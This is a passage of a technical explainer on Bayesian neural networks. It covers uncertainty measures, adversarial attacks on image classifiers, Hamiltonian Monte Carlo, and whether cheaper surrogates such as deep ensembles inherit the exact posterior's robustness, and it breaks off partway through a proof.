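# The robustness of Bayesian neural networks and of the cheaper models that stand in for them

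## Bayesian neural networks, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging over many settings of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, counting each setting in proportion to its plausibility. Ordinary training ends with a single value for each weight, even though many settings usually fit the training data about equally well. Two networks that agree on every training image may therefore give different answers on an image unlike any of them. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the Bayesian approach in the first half of the 1990s.

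Averaging over plausible networks might protect against unfamiliar and hostile inputs in two ways. If the networks' predictions for an unfamiliar input differ, their average will be less confident, which can serve as a warning. A small malicious change to an image that fools one network may also fail to fool the others. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) accordingly introduces these models as a response to overconfidence and adversarial attacks, while *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) argues that they have no inherent robustness to attack. The first question is therefore whether averaging provides this protection. The second is how much of any protection remains when engineers replace the exact average, which nobody can compute for a large network, with an approximation that takes less computation.

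### From prior to prediction

The calculation starts from a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights w that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the labels in the training data D. For a classifier with independent examples, it is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the right labels. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior:

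p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and it only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there were two possible settings with equal prior probability, and the training labels had likelihood 0.08 under the first and 0.02 under the second. Their posterior probabilities would then be 0.8 and 0.2.

To predict the label y of a new input x, the Bayesian network averages the predictions of all settings under the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

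p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

If the two settings above give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 for a new photograph, the posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. In a real network, the integral has one dimension per weight and no closed form, so practitioners either draw samples from the posterior and average their predictions, or use a surrogate such as an ensemble of separately trained networks.

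"Plausible" here means plausible given the prior and the chosen architecture. Two researchers who apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data can get different posteriors if they start with different priors. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the choice of prior affects the posterior and remains under-examined.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the network

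A prediction of 50 per cent can arise in two ways. The photograph may be so blurred that every plausible network hesitates, or each network may be quite sure while they contradict one another. The usual way to separate the cases uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum running over the classes c. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same. The entropy of the averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

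H[p(y | x, D)] = E[H[p(y | x, w)]] + I(y; w | x, D)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected data uncertainty (or aleatoric uncertainty), is the entropy of each network's prediction, averaged over the posterior. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in label uncertainty from knowing the weights. With unlimited data, the posterior narrows to a point and this term vanishes.

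Take two networks with equal posterior weight and two classes. The figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Probability of "cat" from each network | Total | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

The average is 0.5 in every row, so total entropy is the same throughout, but mutual information distinguishes the rows. More training data might show which network is right in the first row, whereas more data of the same kind would make no difference in the second.

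The third row shows a weakness of mutual information. The two networks would pick different labels, yet their mutual information is almost zero because both spread their probability widely. Gillis and Trappenberg trace this criticism to Wimmer and colleagues (2023). *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance, and that existing estimators perform almost at random when labels are appreciably noisy. The paper instead splits the variance of each class probability, which for the first row gives 0.09 of data (aleatoric) uncertainty and 0.16 of epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that the split between the two is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as aleatoric under one class of models and epistemic under another. Mutual information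 is still the standard measure, and most claims about Bayesian networks and unfamiliar inputs depend on it or on total entropy.

### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile ones

"Out of distribution" is the usual label for inputs that differ from the training data, but it is too broad. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal argue that the term's ambiguity could lead people to mistake progress in limited cases for general progress.

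Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct label for each input, given by p(y | x), stays the same (Mukhoti, 2023, *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*). This happens, for example, when a network trained on handwritten letters is tested on typed ones. Every typed "g" still has a correct label, so a good model should predict it, or at least become less confident as its accuracy drops.

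Under semantic shift, a model receives inputs that belong to none of the classes it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that can only answer "cat" or "dog" and receives a picture of an airplane. Both answers are wrong, so the only good response is to decline.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated limit, to make the model give a wrong answer. For example, changing the brightness of each pixel in a small photograph of a cat by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 can make a classifier output "dog", although a person still sees a cat. This resembles covariate shift in that the correct label stays the same, but an attacker looks for the worst change the limit allows, whereas fog or a new camera alters images without regard to the network's weak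 points. A model can therefore handle random noise of a given size well and still fail on a deliberate change of the same size or smaller.

### How an attacker finds the change

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, ŷ(x) for the model's prediction and η for the change. The attacker tries to solve

maximise L(ŷ(x + η), y), subject to |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here L is the loss, usually the negative log of the probability the model gives the true label, and ε is the limit. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Feng and colleagues use the usual limits of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They assume a white-box attacker, who has the whole model and, if it is Bayesian, can sample from its posterior.

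The problem has no general exact solution, so attackers follow the gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel brightens. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes a single step:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(ŷ(x), y))

Each pixel moves by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other permitted change would raise it more. The small moves also add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, and moving each by 8/255 in the worst direction raises a linear loss by about 96 times its average steepness per value, even though no single value changes visibly.

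Real losses curve, and one long step can overshoot. Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(ŷ(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y))]

The projection Π moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the limit. Ten, twenty or forty steps are standard. A model's robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that it still classifies correctly. Any measured value is only an upper bound, since a better attack might lower it. The bound can be very loose when gradients vanish or point the wrong way, because the attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist. This is called gradient masking.

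An attacker of a Bayesian network must also choose which loss to differentiate. The network predicts by averaging the predictions of sampled networks, so the attack should raise the loss of that average prediction. Raising the average of the separate losses is a weaker attack. For example, with three sampled networks and two classes, one change to the input might lower the probability of the true label to 0.0001 in the first network and leave it at 0.9 in the other two. The average loss is then about 3.1, but the average prediction still gives the true label a probability of 0.6, so the label comes out right. Another change might bring the probability to 0.4 in all three networks. The average loss is then only 0.92, but the label is wrong. An attacker who maximises the average loss would pick the first change and conclude that the network had withstood the attack.

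### Calibration and the option to decline

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. The common summary is expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. If 600 predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another 400 have 0.70 and 0.60, the error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. The result depends on where the bins fall. A useless model can also score well, since one that answers "50 per cent" to everything in an evenly balanced two-class test is perfectly calibrated. For that reason Gillis and Trappenberg recommend using several measures together, including the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when predictions are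 informative as well as calibrated. They add that good calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its uncertainty, usually the total entropy, is at or below a threshold, and otherwise rejects the input. Lowering the threshold raises the rejection rate, and if the model tends to be more uncertain about inputs it would get wrong, accuracy on the remaining inputs rises too. Average selective accuracy (ASA) is the accuracy on the inputs the model does not reject, averaged over rejection rates from 0 to 99 per cent.

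An ASA score means little unless the test mixture is known. Feng and colleagues use half clean and half attacked images. Suppose the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one incorrectly. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so at a rejection rate r of up to one half, the accuracy on the rest is 0.5/(1 − r), which rises from 50 to 100 per cent. The average accuracy over all rejection rates is about 85 per cent. Rejecting at random gives 50, and a detector that rejects all the clean images first gets about 15. Feng and colleagues give the upper and lower limits as 87.5 and 12.5, which would be right if accuracy changed linearly with the rejection rate. Any score below 50 on such a mixture means that the uncertainty ranks the inputs backwards.

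Studies of unfamiliar inputs often report AUROC instead, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Under either metric, entropy still measures doubt about which of the available labels is correct. Li and colleagues stress that this differs from doubt about whether the input belongs with the familiar data at all. An ambiguous picture of a cat can have high entropy, and an airplane that shares a few features with dogs can have low entropy.

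### The interest from AI safety, and the doubts

Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue for Bayesian deep learning in safety-critical work partly because a system with reliable uncertainty could refer doubtful cases to a person. They name the amount of computation required as the main obstacle. Bengio (2023), in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, discussed a more ambitious use of the posterior, as a basis for quantitative safety guarantees.

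In a 2022 forum post, *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?*, Hobbhahn wrote that he had begun a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning for the sake of AI safety but now thought other paths more promising. He wrote that Bayesian versions of large models arrived years late and that their uncertainty estimates were not that great. He also doubted that quantifying uncertainty mattered much for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, because measuring misalignment does not correct it. His later overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, suggests that probably fewer than one in a hundred safety researchers should work on the subject. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, the report of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, acknowledges that Bayesian deep learning often underdelivers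 and attributes this partly to researchers expecting too much of Bayesian methods.

Sebastian Farquhar, another researcher in the field, answered Hobbhahn the same day. He wrote that he had started his own doctorate with the same reasoning and shared the doubts about long-term safety. He agreed that existing approximations have big flaws, but held that probability still describes the correct way to learn from evidence, and that many of the ways advanced AI could go wrong involve dangerous mistakes of generalisation. Hobbhahn had counted ensembles among the simple non-Bayesian techniques that do at least as well as Bayesian ones. Farquhar called that description controversial, since researchers disagree about whether ensembles work because they approximate the Bayesian integral.

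## Exact posteriors, their surrogates and what inheriting a property means

Hobbhahn and Farquhar disagreed over whether ensembles work because they approximate the Bayesian integral. Settling this requires comparing ensembles with a network whose predictions actually come from its posterior. Researchers call such a network a "proper" or "true" Bayesian neural network, but the terms can mean three different things.

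### Exact inference, temperature 1 and a prior one believes

In one sense of the term, a Bayesian neural network uses exact inference. The researcher specifies a prior and a likelihood, and the network predicts with the posterior given by Bayes' rule, or with samples from a method that converges to that posterior.

Another meaning concerns the temperature T, a number that sharpens or flattens the posterior:

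p_T(w | D) ∝ (p(D | w) p(w))^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and below 1 it shifts weight toward the most plausible settings. The two settings in the earlier example had posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales them to 0.94 and 0.06, which raises the averaged probability of "cat" from 0.78 to 0.86.

The last meaning is about the prior itself, which should express what the researcher believes before seeing the data.

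A model can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, sampled from posteriors at T = 1 with an asymptotically exact method, but they chose the prior's variance by its accuracy on validation data, so it hardly represents a prior belief. They also ran the same sampler at temperatures from 0.03 to 10. At T = 0.1 the sampling is just as exact, but the target is no longer the Bayesian posterior. With a Gaussian prior, this target is what Bayes' rule would give if every training example counted ten times and the prior had a tenth of its variance. A crude approximation at T = 1, with a prior that reflects its user's actual beliefs, fails only on exactness.

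Researchers disagree about whether the usual priors describe what anyone believes. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, defends vague priors over weights as a fair description, since people seldom prefer one setting of the weights to another and the architecture already restricts which functions are likely. But Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a wide prior on the weights amounts to a strong belief that the true classifier makes very confident predictions, and that the data never override this belief because the network can fit any labels. For some test images, some of their sampled networks gave the true label a probability near 1 and others a probability near 0. The average of such networks can still be well calibrated, but few people would say that the prior describes their beliefs. Accuracy is little help in choosing a better one. On IMDB, a set of film reviews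 to classify as positive or negative, three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent.

"Proper" is therefore best kept for exact inference at temperature 1 under any stated prior, with the prior as a separate matter for criticism.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo step by step

The reference method for exact inference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It needs only the log posterior up to a constant, f(w) = log p(D | w) + log p(w), and its gradient. The denominator p(D), which nobody can compute, drops out because HMC only compares one setting of the weights with another. The method is usually pictured as a ball rolling without friction over a landscape of height −f(w), where plausible weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration has four steps.

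1. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum m, with one number per weight, from a standard bell curve.
2. Let the ball roll. Its path has no closed form, so the computer takes many short "leapfrog" steps of size Δ. Each consists of m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w), then w ← w + Δm, then m ← m + (Δ/2)∇f(w) again.
3. Compare the total energy, E = −f(w) + ½‖m‖², at the start and the end. On the true path E would stay constant, so any change is an error due to the finite steps. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(E_start − E_end)).
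4. After a rejection, keep the old weights and count them once more as a sample. Either way, begin again with a fresh push.

Suppose a model has one weight, w, whose posterior is the standard normal distribution, so f(w) = −w²/2 up to a constant. A leapfrog step of size 0.5 from w = 1 and m = 1 leads to w = 1.375 and m = 0.406. This raises the energy E from 1 to 1.028, so the method accepts the move with a probability of 97 per cent. This acceptance test, the Metropolis–Hastings correction, removes the bias that the finite steps would otherwise cause. A chain that runs long enough then visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability.

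A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo trajectory has to be long, or successive samples will be nearly the same network. Izmailov and colleagues set its length to πα/2, where α is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were a spherical Gaussian with that standard deviation, a trajectory of this length would swap position and momentum completely, and each sample would be independent of the one before.

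### What it took to run HMC on a modern network

Their main network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced its usual batch normalisation layers because these make the output for one training image depend on the others in its batch, which leaves no clean likelihood. They also replaced the usual kinked activation function with a smooth one, which raised the acceptance rate. They left out data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images, because the resulting objective is not a valid likelihood. They cut the training set from 50,000 images to 40,960 so that it divided evenly among 512 of Google's TPU chips.

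The prior variance was 1/5, so α is 0.447 and the roll has length 0.702. With steps of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps, and each step needs a gradient over the whole training set, which is about one epoch of ordinary training. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 iterations of each as burn-in and kept the next 240. That makes 3 × 290 × 70,248, or about 61 million epochs. One ordinary network took 500 epochs and a deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000, so HMC needed over 2,000 times the computation of a large ensemble. Each sample took about an hour on the 512 chips. Larger steps would have reduced the computation, but in a trial the average acceptance probability fell from 72 per cent at the smallest step size to 22 per cent at one ten times larger.

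It is harder to tell whether the chains had reached the posterior. The main check was R̂, which compares a quantity's variance across all the chains combined with its average variance within one chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same range, while a large value means they are stuck in different regions. For the predicted class probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91 per cent of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98 per cent on IMDB. For some individual weights it was very large, so the chains did not sample the same distribution over weights. Two other observations support convergence in the predictions. Performance on CIFAR-10 levelled off after about 50 iterations, and two or three chains did only slightly better than one for the same amount of computation.

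In the same paper, one chain's averaged prediction picked the same label as the average of the other two on 94 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images, but on only 86 per cent of corrupted versions of them. With perfect sampling and enough samples, the chains would agree almost everywhere. The reference is therefore less certain on corrupted images, the kind of input for which people want to use it. Izmailov and colleagues concede that no diagnostic can rule out an undiscovered region with most of the posterior's mass.

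Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position: The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, doubt that comparing chains by their weights or their predictions is a reliable check of convergence. Disagreement over weights can be harmless, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes a network's weights but not its function. Agreement over predictions can mislead, because it favours chains that resemble one another. Sommer and Rügamer consider a proper convergence test for Bayesian neural networks an open problem.

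### Cheaper samplers since 2021

Later samplers need far less computation, largely because they start from trained networks. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues, 2025) combines ordinary training with a sampler that moves at constant total energy and keeps changing direction slightly at random. The method is a version of the Bayesian deep ensemble, which trains several networks from different random starts, runs a short sampling chain from each and averages all the samples. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the sampler to mini-batches, so each step uses only a small random portion of the training data.

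Sommer and Rügamer's position paper of May 2026 goes further and claims that, once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that produced it, whereas older methods took ten or a hundred times as long. On a small regression task, an ensemble needed 35 networks to match one chain of 1,000 samples, and it ran for longer. On CIFAR-10, a sampled ResNet-18 with 11 million weights was 91 per cent accurate, against 90 per cent for a deep ensemble. In a partial fine-tuning of the language model Llama 3, sampling raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.80 to 0.95, although the loss on English text was slightly worse. Several of these comparisons come from Sommer and Rügamer's own group. Prediction also takes more computation, up to 1,000 times that of one network by their estimate, because every stored sample has to process every new input.

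The new samplers need less computation, but there is less reason to treat their results as exact. Many of them omit the acceptance test. Sommer and Rügamer defend this by arguing that, with small steps, the error the test corrects is small compared with the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. They also say that nobody can guarantee convergence for such networks with a realistic amount of computation. Short chains can add a further problem, because if each one stays in the region where training left it, every region gets the same share of the average, whatever its posterior probability. By a strict standard, a Bayesian deep ensemble of this kind is therefore a rich surrogate for a proper Bayesian neural network.

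Better predictions also do not show that a model is closer to the exact posterior. In *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026) compared the average log probability of the right label, where higher is better, on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Sixteen separately trained vision transformers scored −0.905, and 1,600 samples from chains that started at those networks scored −0.759. A selection of 16 samples, one per chain, scored slightly better still, at −0.755. The selection rule stops a chain once its samples clearly beat the starting network on validation data and drops a chain that never does. They acknowledge that this deliberately favours networks that perform well, while most of a posterior's mass can lie where the likelihood is lower than at the peak. The smaller set therefore predicts better without approximating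 the posterior better. On a task of predicting people's income, sampling brought no detectable gain over the trained networks.

### What each surrogate computes and discards

Most practitioners use even simpler surrogates. The table lists the common ones, and "region" in it means a group of neighbouring weight settings that all fit the data well.

| Surrogate | What it computes | What it discards |
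|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | An independent Gaussian for each weight, with the product as close to the posterior as possible | Correlations between weights, and usually all regions but one |
| Function-space variational inference | A fit to the posterior over the network's outputs instead of its weights | Functions outside the chosen family, and behaviour at inputs where the fit makes no comparison |
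| Monte Carlo dropout | The average over random thinnings of one trained network | Every network that is not a thinning of that one |
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around one trained network, with widths from the curvature of the loss | Other regions, and any lopsided shape of its own region |
| Last-layer methods | A posterior for the final layer only | All doubt about the features that the earlier layers extract |
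| SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) | A Gaussian fitted to the weights that training passes through near its end | Other regions, and any guarantee that the spread matches the posterior's |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | A noisy walk with mini-batch gradients, whose stops serve as samples | The acceptance test, and with it the removal of bias |
| Deep ensemble | The equal average of separately trained networks | The spread within each region, and the regions' relative probabilities |
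| Distilled posterior | One network, or a few, trained to reproduce the average of many samples | Disagreement between the samples, if the student learns only their average |

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation problem. It picks a simple family of distributions q(w) and maximises

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) = log p(D) − KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. We can estimate the left side from samples of q. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the left side brings q closer to the posterior. The direction of the divergence matters. KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q/p) under q, so it penalizes q heavily for covering places where the posterior is almost zero and only lightly for missing places where the posterior is high.

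Suppose a one-dimensional posterior has two equal peaks of width 1, at −5 and +5. A Gaussian that covers only one peak has a divergence from the posterior of log 2, or 0.69. A Gaussian with the mean and variance of the whole posterior has a divergence of about 3.7, because it puts much of its probability in the empty middle. The optimiser therefore settles on one peak, and if the networks at the two peaks disagree about an input, the fitted distribution shows none of that disagreement. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) proposes to avoid this collapse by matching the gradients of the fitted and posterior log densities instead.

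The function-space version is attractive because people care about predictions, not weights. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the objective is often convex in the space of functions, but that this advantage disappears in practice. The method still has to describe its functions with a finite set of parameters, and the divergence between two distributions over functions is hard to approximate.

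The Laplace approximation replaces the log posterior around the trained weights w* with a quadratic, −½(w − w*)ᵀH(w − w*) plus a constant, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at w*. The approximate posterior is then a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so practitioners keep only its diagonal or some blocks, or apply the method to the last layer alone.

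Monte Carlo dropout has the weakest connection to a posterior. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) write in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that it can be loosely interpreted as sampling from a restrictive variational family. At a fixed dropout rate, the random masks vary as much after a million training examples as after a hundred, whereas a posterior narrows with more data.

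Stochastic-gradient samplers are the methods on the list most similar to HMC. The simplest, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, repeats w ← w + (ε/2)∇f̂(w) + √ε ξ, where f̂ is an estimate of f from a mini-batch and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. Without ξ, this would be ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues regard such methods as fundamentally biased, because they skip the acceptance test and the mini-batches add more noise.

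When distillation trains a student network only on the average prediction of several networks, it loses their epistemic uncertainty, which accuracy does not measure. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the student outputs 0.5, just as it would if both had given 0.5. Sommer and Rügamer want "distillation" to mean compressing a large set of samples into a smaller one, which would keep some of the disagreement among the samples.

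### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Wilson counts deep ensembles as Bayesian because he takes the defining feature of a Bayesian method to be marginalisation, or averaging over settings of the weights, rather than the use of a prior or Bayes' rule. A network trained to maximise the posterior uses both of these but is not Bayesian in his sense, because it relies on a single setting. It can be described as approximating the posterior with a single spike. A deep ensemble uses several well-placed spikes, so it should approximate the average over weights better. Wilson adds that a spike helps only if its network predicts differently from the others, since two networks that compute the same function are redundant in the average. On this account, ensembles beat many methods usually labelled Bayesian because they explore several regions instead of one. He concedes that ensembles also use far more computation,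 and that the methods confined to one region might be preferable if both used the same amount.

*Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) objects that exploring several regions does not guarantee sampling from the right distribution. Members of an ordinary ensemble lack the injected noise that Langevin methods need to sample correctly, and only their random starting weights and mini-batch noise can lead them to different regions. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) states that for the approximation to be good, the runs must end at different peaks, and the peaks must be sharp and about equally high. The training procedure does not ensure either condition.

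Wild and colleagues put the disagreement into one formula. They consider every distribution Q over the weights and minimise

L(Q) = ∫ ℓ(w) dQ(w) + λ D(Q, P)

where ℓ is the training loss, P a reference distribution and D a measure of distance between Q and P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, P the prior, D the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the minimiser is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Standard variational inference minimises the same expression but restricts Q to a simple family. Deep ensembles correspond to λ = 0, with no restriction on Q and no term that ties it to the prior.

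They then prove where an ensemble ends up when λ = 0. If the loss has separate local minima m₁, m₂ and so on, and training follows the gradient exactly, the distribution of each member converges to

Q∞ = Σᵢ Q₀(Θᵢ) δ(mᵢ)

Here Θᵢ is the set of starting weights from which training leads to mᵢ, Q₀(Θᵢ) is the chance that a random start falls in that set, and δ(mᵢ) is a spike at mᵢ. The formula does not include the posterior probability of a region. Suppose two regions have posterior probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, but 70 per cent of random starts lead to the less probable region. The posterior predictive is 0.78, whereas a large ensemble converges to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48, and adding members only reduces the random variation around that figure. Real networks have continuous valleys of minima instead of separate points, but Wild and colleagues maintain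 that the result still depends on the starting distribution. They conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

They added the missing noise and prior so that each member converges to the posterior, but this made little practical difference, and no method was consistently best across eight regression data sets. They attribute this to there being far fewer members than minima. In a toy problem with 2,000 minima and 20 members, 16 members each ended up alone in a minimum with every method. Each member then stays near the minimum it first reached, and noise only moves it around within that region. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, similarly concludes from the literature that ensembles do not converge to the posterior, yet methods that do converge fail to beat them.

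Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by changing the prior. If a prior puts all its probability on settings with the same likelihood, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior. An equal mixture of spikes at the members of an ensemble is such a prior if every member reaches the maximum of the likelihood. The ensemble's average is then an exact posterior average. This prior is also one of those that maximise p(D), which is how empirical Bayes chooses a prior from the data.

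The proof is correct under its assumptions, but it shows that exactness alone guarantees little. Such an ensemble qualifies as exact inference at temperature 1, with a prior that nobody could have held before training. Any distribution over the best-fitting networks would qualify equally well, even one that puts all its probability on a single network. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call the prior too strong because it makes the inference trivial. They see no conflict between their result and that of Wild and colleagues, who keep the prior fixed.

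For a prior fixed in advance, a deep ensemble is not a posterior average and does not become one as it grows. Its predictions may still be close to those of a posterior average. Izmailov and colleagues found that their ensemble of 50 networks was closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference was, although still clearly distinct from HMC. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) treats an ensemble as an approximate posterior made of spikes and tries to improve it by adding some spread around each. How closely an ensemble matches the posterior average therefore has to be measured, and the result can differ between data sets.

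### Four cases of inheritance

A surrogate may be close to the exact posterior and still behave as it does for some other reason. A surrogate inherits a property if the exact posterior has that property and the surrogate has it because it approximates that posterior. For any property, such as resistance to a certain attack, there are four possible findings.

If both models have the property, the surrogate may have inherited it, but this is unproven because the two may have it for different reasons. Averaging brings some benefits even when the members don't come from a posterior. The log loss of an averaged prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the members, whatever the members are. If two members give the right label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average loss is 0.65 and the loss of their averaged prediction is 0.51. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also cite work by Abe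 and colleagues (2022 and 2024), who found that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble had equally good uncertainty estimates. If so, the ensemble's good uncertainty estimates come from its greater accuracy, and it would have them even if its members were a poor sample of the posterior. To show inheritance, an experimenter has to vary how well the surrogate approximates the posterior, hold accuracy and the number of averaged networks fixed, and test whether the property depends on the quality of the approximation.

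If only the exact posterior has the property, the approximation has lost it. For example, the Gaussian fitted to one of two peaks cannot represent the disagreement between them, which the exact posterior does represent. A better approximation should restore the property, so this finding is a reason to use more computation for inference.

Sometimes only the surrogate has the property. Izmailov and colleagues, for example, found that their deep ensemble was more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. Such a result should not be credited to Bayesian inference, because a surrogate cannot inherit a property the posterior lacks. The property must come from something else, such as the training procedure or errors in the approximation, and making the approximation more faithful could remove it. The surrogate may still be the better tool, but its users cannot use theorems about exact posteriors to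 explain why it works or to predict when it will stop working.

If neither the exact posterior nor its surrogate has the property, more accurate inference will not produce it under the same prior and architecture. A different prior gives a different posterior, which might have the property.

All four findings depend on knowing what the exact posterior does, and for all but very small networks that knowledge comes from samplers such as HMC. If the chains missed an important region of the posterior, a property that seems unique to the surrogate may also belong to the posterior.

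## The argument from uncertainty away from the data

One argument that the exact posterior protects against attack rests on the idea that plausible networks agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Gal and Smith (2018) used this idea in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* to prove that an attacker cannot get a confident wrong answer from an idealised Bayesian neural network. If the attacker alters an image slightly, it stays close to the training data and the answer does not change. If the attacker alters it more, the plausible networks disagree and their average is no longer confident.

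### The premises

The theorem covers two classes, 0 and 1. The posterior predictive probability of class 1, p(x), must be a continuous function of the input x. A prediction is confident if p(x) is above 1 − ε or below ε, and Gal and Smith suggest ε = 0.1. They count an input as an adversarial example if it is far from the training data but gets a confident prediction, such as a "garbage" image that resembles nothing. They also count a small change to an input that turns a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other.

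This definition is narrower than the usual one. Suppose an attack on a picture of a cat lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.2. The label is now wrong, so the attack reduces robust accuracy, but Gal and Smith would not call it adversarial, because the wrong class has a probability of only 0.8. A network that satisfies their theorem can therefore still have poor robust accuracy, as long as it is unsure when it errs.

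The theorem has four premises:

1. No training input appears with both labels.
2. Every network in the average fits the training data perfectly, with probability 1 for the right label.
3. The networks are invariant to every transformation that preserves the correct label. If moving a digit sideways does not change which digit it is, it must not change the output either.
4. Each training point lies in a ball within which the prediction is confident, and everywhere outside these balls the mutual information is greater than H(ε), the entropy of a prediction of ε.

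The invariance premise lets the proof treat every transformed copy of a training image as a training point, even if there are infinitely many copies. Nobody has to train on the copies, because the architecture guarantees that each one gets the same output as the original.

The uncertainty premise requires the plausible networks to disagree strongly at every point away from the data. For ε = 0.1, the threshold H(ε) is 0.325 nats, and the maximum possible with two classes is 0.693. The earlier pair of networks, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, just passes at 0.368, but a pair with 0.8 and 0.2 reaches only 0.193.

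### The proof

At a training point of class 1, p equals 1. Since p is continuous, it stays above 1 − ε within some distance δ of that point, and the same reasoning applies to class 0. Each training point therefore has a ball around it in which the predicted class stays the same.

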